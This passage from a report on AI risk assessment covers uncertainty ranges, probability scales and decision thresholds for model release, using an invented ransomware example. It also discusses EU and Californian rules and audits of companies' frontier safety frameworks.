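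The broader approach has drawbacks. A node with six parents, each with four possible states, needs probabilities for 4,096 combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and filters adapting to each other. Modelers usually handle this by repeating the nodes for each time period, which requires even more estimates.

The phishing network is an illustration rather than a finished risk model, and according to the paper, there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities the network needs. SaferAI's mapping question is one possible method, so the two approaches could be combined. The paper also describes Monte Carlo simulation as typically requiring established historical data, but SaferAI runs it on experts' ranges inside a Bayesian network.

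Neither kind of network can determine how much risk is acceptable. If the result is a 15% chance that the risk is intolerable, a developer or regulator still needs a rule for what to do at that probability.

### Checking a risk model without outcomes

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, and the data are poor even for ransomware. Assessors can still test how much a result depends on its assumptions, compare it with the results of other risk models, and check parts of it against experiments.

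Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. Suppose the limit in the invented example is ten successful attacks a year. Moving one step's chance from the bottom to the top of its 90% range raises the result from 1.8 to 7.2, so no single step pushes the result over the limit. But if two steps are at the top of their ranges, the result is 14.4. An assessor who tested the steps one at a time would miss this. The assumed correlation also raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 8% to 21%.

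Jackson and colleagues recommend running several risk models with different structures side by side. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI risk models have no comparable track record, so any weights would be a matter of judgment. If three models predicted 3, 5 and 40 successful attacks, their average of 16 would match none of them. Finding the assumption that led one model to predict 40 would be more useful. How rigorous the estimate must be also depends on the decision. A rough estimate that leaves out some risks may be enough to choose between two safeguards, while enforcing a limit calls for a cautious upper estimate.

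Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. When Murray and colleagues gave simulated experts comparable results from Cybench and BountyBench, the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but both sets of estimates could be wrong in the same way. *Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes comparing a network's output with red-team results, which would be a fair test only if those results had not already been used as inputs to the network.

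Experiments offer a stronger check on parts of a risk model. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and then compare them with the results. One of its risk models also implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more real ransomware attacks that both steal and lock data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Finding no increase would count heavily against the estimate, but if there were one, AI might not be the only cause, because AI models, criminal markets and defences are all changing at once.

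Jackson and colleagues also want assessors to record each assumption with its evidence, so they know what to revise when something changes. A much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update before the next scheduled review.

### The dispute over numbers

Critics have good reasons to distrust these totals. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues warned that a very detailed risk model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind it are sparse. SaferAI's human and simulated panels gave very different estimates of the increase in ransomware risk, and no observed outcomes show which is closer. Some baseline data come from companies that sell protection and may exaggerate the threat. People can also quote "$48 million a year" without the range or the assumptions.

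Verbal ratings rest on assumptions too, and they make disagreements harder to see. Expert A, who expects 1.2 successful attacks, and Expert B, who expects 10, could both call the risk "moderate" and believe they agree, even though their estimates differ at every step. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing detailed figures despite the uncertainty. Their own report supports this, since readers can spot the mismatched success rates in its ransomware scenario only because the team published both.

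This is a strong reason to do the calculation and publish it, but it gives little support for letting the total decide whether to release a model. A developer can use the calculation to find the step on which experts differ most, pay for a trial of that step and then repeat the calculation. But if the limit were $30 million a year, the evidence could not show whether a model adds $28 million or $31 million.

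## Reporting results with uncertainty bounds

A developer that reports "$28 million a year" against a limit of $30 million has left out how far off the figure could be. Adding a 90% range helps only if readers know what the range covers.

### What a range can mean

The same pair of numbers can describe four different things:

| Source of the spread | Example | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
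| Sampling error | 12 of 20 testers run malicious code, so the 95% interval for the success rate is 39–78% | More testers |
| One expert's uncertainty | An expert thinks there are between 5 and 40 gangs | Better evidence about gangs |
| Disagreement between experts | One expert expects 1.2 successful attacks a year and another expects 10 | Testing the assumption on which they differ |
| Variation between years | If the average is 3.6 successful attacks, nearly all years will have between one and seven | Nothing, but it evens out over time |

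The estimate for the three-step attack in the previous section had a median of 3.6 successes a year and a 90% range from 1.1 to 12. That range came from the experts' uncertainty about the yearly average. An insurer who mistook it for ordinary variation between years would expect good and bad years to cancel out and plan for 26 to 46 successful attacks over ten years. But if the true average is 12, every year will tend to be bad, and the total will be about 120.

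Combining the two kinds of spread gives a range of 0 to 13 attacks for next year. This range is right for someone planning only for next year, but it doesn't show how much of the spread more research could remove. The assessor should therefore report the range for the average separately from the range for a single year, and list the experts' individual estimates beside them.

Sampling error is easy to calculate, so it is often the only uncertainty reported. The interval of 39–78% accounts for chance in which 20 people were tested. It doesn't account for the possibility that criminals are less patient than testers, or that real networks are harder to attack than the mock one.

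### When rare attacks cause much of the harm

SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate the risk from rare, enormous losses, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

A hypothetical addition to their ransomware baseline shows why. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year at $815,000 each, or $104 million. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 goes through a software supplier, reaches thousands of small firms at once and costs $5 billion. That adds $500,000 to the average cost of an attack and raises expected losses to $168 million a year. Yet there is an 88% chance that ten years of records contain no such attack. Experts who relied on those records would miss more than a third of the expected loss, even if their estimates agreed closely.

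Even a correct average would not show how much losses vary from year to year. In this example, losses stay near $104 million in 78 years out of 79 and exceed $5 billion in the other. A range of $100 million to $250 million would contain the true average of $168 million, but no single year's losses would be close to that average.

Murray and colleagues say their method can support claims such as an "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Their simulation supports a narrower claim, about the probability that *expected* damage exceeds $Y, because it draws each factor once and does not simulate individual years. They list as a possible extension a two-level simulation, in which an outer loop would draw values for the factors and an inner loop would use them to simulate many separate years. This would still need an estimate of the rare attacks, so the assessor has to ask the panel about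 them directly.

### Four ways to write the same result

Suppose the developer asks its panel to estimate the yearly chance that the new model causes an attack that costs more than $1 billion and would not otherwise have happened. The panel's median is 0.4%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 3%.

The fullest way to report this is to give the whole distribution. If it is lognormal, the mean is 0.87%, and there is a 23% chance that the true figure is above 1% and a 1% chance that it is above 7%. Readers can apply any decision rule to a distribution, but many will find a probability of a probability hard to follow, and the distribution's exact shape is partly the analyst's choice.

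A short format such as "0.4% (90% range 0.05–3%)" suits most readers, but it leaves out the mean. The assessor should add the mean, which here is more than twice the median of 0.4%.

Reporting the result in a band that spans a factor of ten, like most of those Wisakanto and colleagues use, would give "0.1–1%". This avoids false precision, but a reader could mistake the band for the uncertainty range, which extends into the bands on both sides.

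The last option is a verbal label, such as "very low". It is the shortest, but readers cannot tell which probability the writer had in mind, as with "unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

Some organisations give their probability words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has one scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analysts in American intelligence agencies, has another:

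| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

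A 10% chance counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but not on the US intelligence community's. Neither scale suits rare catastrophes, because the IPCC's lowest term covers both 0.4% and 0.004%, and the American scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. A low likelihood can come with high or low confidence. A gambler can have high confidence that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, while the ransomware panel can have low confidence in its 0.4% estimate. To keep readers from confusing the two, Directive 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

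Defining probability words does not ensure that readers use the definitions. In 1951, American intelligence analysts all approved a sentence calling a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, asked these colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how members of the public in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. Readers tended to place terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term. If the word used for the ransomware panel's 0.4% suggested 10% to some readers, they would overestimate the risk 25-fold. Assessors who use such terms should therefore print the range beside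 the term every time, rather than in a glossary.

### Judgments without a number

Sometimes a panel cannot give a useful number. The ransomware experts may have no basis for estimating how fast a way around the model's safeguards would spread among gangs. They can still report what they think in a form that others can check:

> The panel expects most gangs to learn a working method within weeks of its discovery, because many gangs rent ransomware from the same few suppliers, who could pass the method on. The panel has low confidence in this forecast because it found no records of how such methods have spread among criminals. Two of the nine members disagree because they think a gang would keep its method secret to stop the developer from blocking it. The panel would change its view if a method stayed with one gang for three months.

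The second sentence gives the evidence and the reasoning, so a reader who knows the suppliers can dispute either. The confidence statement shows what is missing. Directive 203 likewise requires American analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to name indicators that would change their judgment.

The report should state how many panel members dissented and why. "Some members disagreed" could mean that one person had a minor objection or that four thought the conclusion was wrong. The dissenters should write the sentence that describes their view, because the majority may unintentionally weaken it. SaferAI sends the combined results back to its experts for comment, which would be a good time to collect dissent.

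The condition for changing the judgment must be observable. "New evidence" is too vague, since anyone could later deny that the evidence was important enough. Even the three months in the example would be hard to check unless the developer could tell which accounts belonged to the same gang.

### One estimate and three decisions

Now suppose that the threshold for the $1 billion attack is 1% a year. Whether the developer may release the model depends on which part of the panel's estimate it compares with the threshold:

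| Release only if this is below 1% | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4% | Release |
| Mean | 0.87% | Release, by a narrow margin |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | 3% | Do not release without further safeguards |

Unlike the median, the mean reflects how high the top estimates are. It is also the panel's overall probability that the attack will happen in a given year, accounting for the panel's uncertainty, so it is the natural choice for someone who wants to minimise expected harm. But it depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about. If the experts were overconfident and their range covered only 80% of the probability, the mean would be 1.4% and the decision would change.

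The upper-bound rule protects against underestimation, but it would block this model even though the panel thinks there is a 77% chance that the risk is below the threshold. To pass, the developer could add safeguards that cut the risk by two-thirds. It could also pay for research to narrow the range, but if the median stayed the same, the range would have to shrink to about 0.16–1%. Or it could game the rule at lower cost by choosing experts who give narrow ranges.

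A fourth rule depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a model that is above the threshold is *r* times as bad as withholding one that is below it, the developer should withhold the model whenever the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With a 23% chance, the developer should withhold it if *r* is more than about 3.3. Many people would set *r* much higher for an attack costing over $1 billion, but a hospital waiting to use the model for diagnosis might not.

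No calculation can settle that value. Koessler and colleagues describe how to treat uncertainty as a normative trade-off, as are how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing risk. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but warn that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They would use thresholds to inform decisions, but not as the sole basis for them.

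Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds, not companies or governments alone. They also agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties, and saw a danger that companies would underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below the thresholds. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, so it may have made them seem more widely accepted than they are.

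Whoever sets the threshold should decide at the same time which figure it applies to, such as the median or the upper bound. With a range this wide, a 1% limit on the upper bound is as strict as a limit of about 0.13% on the median. If a company could choose the figure after seeing the estimate, it could pick one that lets its model pass.

Setting two risk limits can make the release decision less abrupt. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If an AI system's risk fell between two such limits, the developer could release it with restrictions while gathering more evidence.

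### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm. These estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a matrix entry of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

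The Code does not require uncertainty bounds on the estimate, but several other duties concern uncertainty:

- When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company must include a safety margin. The margin has to take account of possible weaknesses in the tests and safeguards, and the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration.
- The company's report to the EU's AI Office must justify why the risk is acceptable, give details of the margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
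- The report must explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.
- If the company cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

These duties cover much of what a good qualitative judgment needs, but they don't cover dissent. A company could satisfy the wording on estimates with an estimate of "moderate", though it must also use methods that are at least state of the art. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define state-of-the-art methods. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

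California's law is less specific. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, shows that large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The law prescribes no format for the results and does not rule out a purely qualitative assessment with no probability or range.

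The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that published the 0.4% and withheld the 3% might be taking a legal risk, though the law does not address this case.

The ransomware example probably falls outside the Californian definition. Under that definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so even a $5 billion attack might not qualify if a gang directed the model. The European definition of cyber risk is broader, covering large-scale, sophisticated attacks and also making it much easier for criminals to start carrying out cyberattacks.

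In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. They write that California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require in companies' frameworks. Requiring companies to state what each reported range covers would be a modest addition.

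### What audits have found

Published frameworks seldom state a risk limit precise enough to compare with an uncertainty range. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

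The standard was demanding because the criteria came from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, through a framework from SaferAI, where the auditors worked. The auditors also scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Still, a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, so companies could not fix this part just by copying each other.

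Readers also need to know whether the threshold has changed since the last report. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks. In their own accounts, companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes (95% confidence interval 59–69%). Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

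The ten-point interval around the 64% covers only one kind of uncertainty. The figure falls to 30% under a more lenient standard, which gives companies credit for mentioning the general class of commitment, so the choice of definition changes the result by far more than the width of the interval. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

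The European Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, and California requires a justification for material changes. Zhu argues that neither rule requires a company to list every changed commitment. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent policy revisions, which show every change in the text, but readers still have to work out which changes matter.

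Audits of system cards and other model reports have concentrated on benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks recent reports against STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. That version of STREAM does not cover uplift studies or red teaming, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe its expert judgments poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that a high completeness score on any such checklist shows that a developer has documented its tests, not that the tests were rigorous.

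### A model entry for the ransomware example

All the figures in this entry are invented, including the $20 million baseline and the $28 million mean uplift carried over from the first section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much would general release of the model, with its current safeguards, add to small firms' ransomware losses in 2027? |
| Baseline | $20 million a year without the model |
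| Estimate | Median $22 million extra, mean $28 million, 90% range $7–69 million |
| What the range covers | The experts' uncertainty and disagreement about an average year, but not variation between years |
| Rare large losses | An extra 0.4% chance a year of an attack costing over $1 billion (mean 0.87%, 90% range 0.05–3%) |
| Evidence | Nine-member panel; a saturated hacking benchmark; 400 hours of red-team testing without a failure; no trial with human attackers |
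| Confidence | Low, because nobody has measured how much the model helps people |
| Dissent | The experts' medians ran from $8 million to $60 million. The highest came from an expert who thinks gangs would sell a way around the safeguards, and the lowest from one who thinks small firms are already easy targets. |
| Rule, set by the regulator before the assessment | General release only if the chance of exceeding each limit is at most 10% |
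| Result | 33% chance of exceeding $30 million and 23% chance of exceeding the 1% limit, so access for vetted security firms only |
| What would change the decision | A trial on a mock network that brings both chances below 10% |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if someone gets past the safeguards or the developer changes the model |
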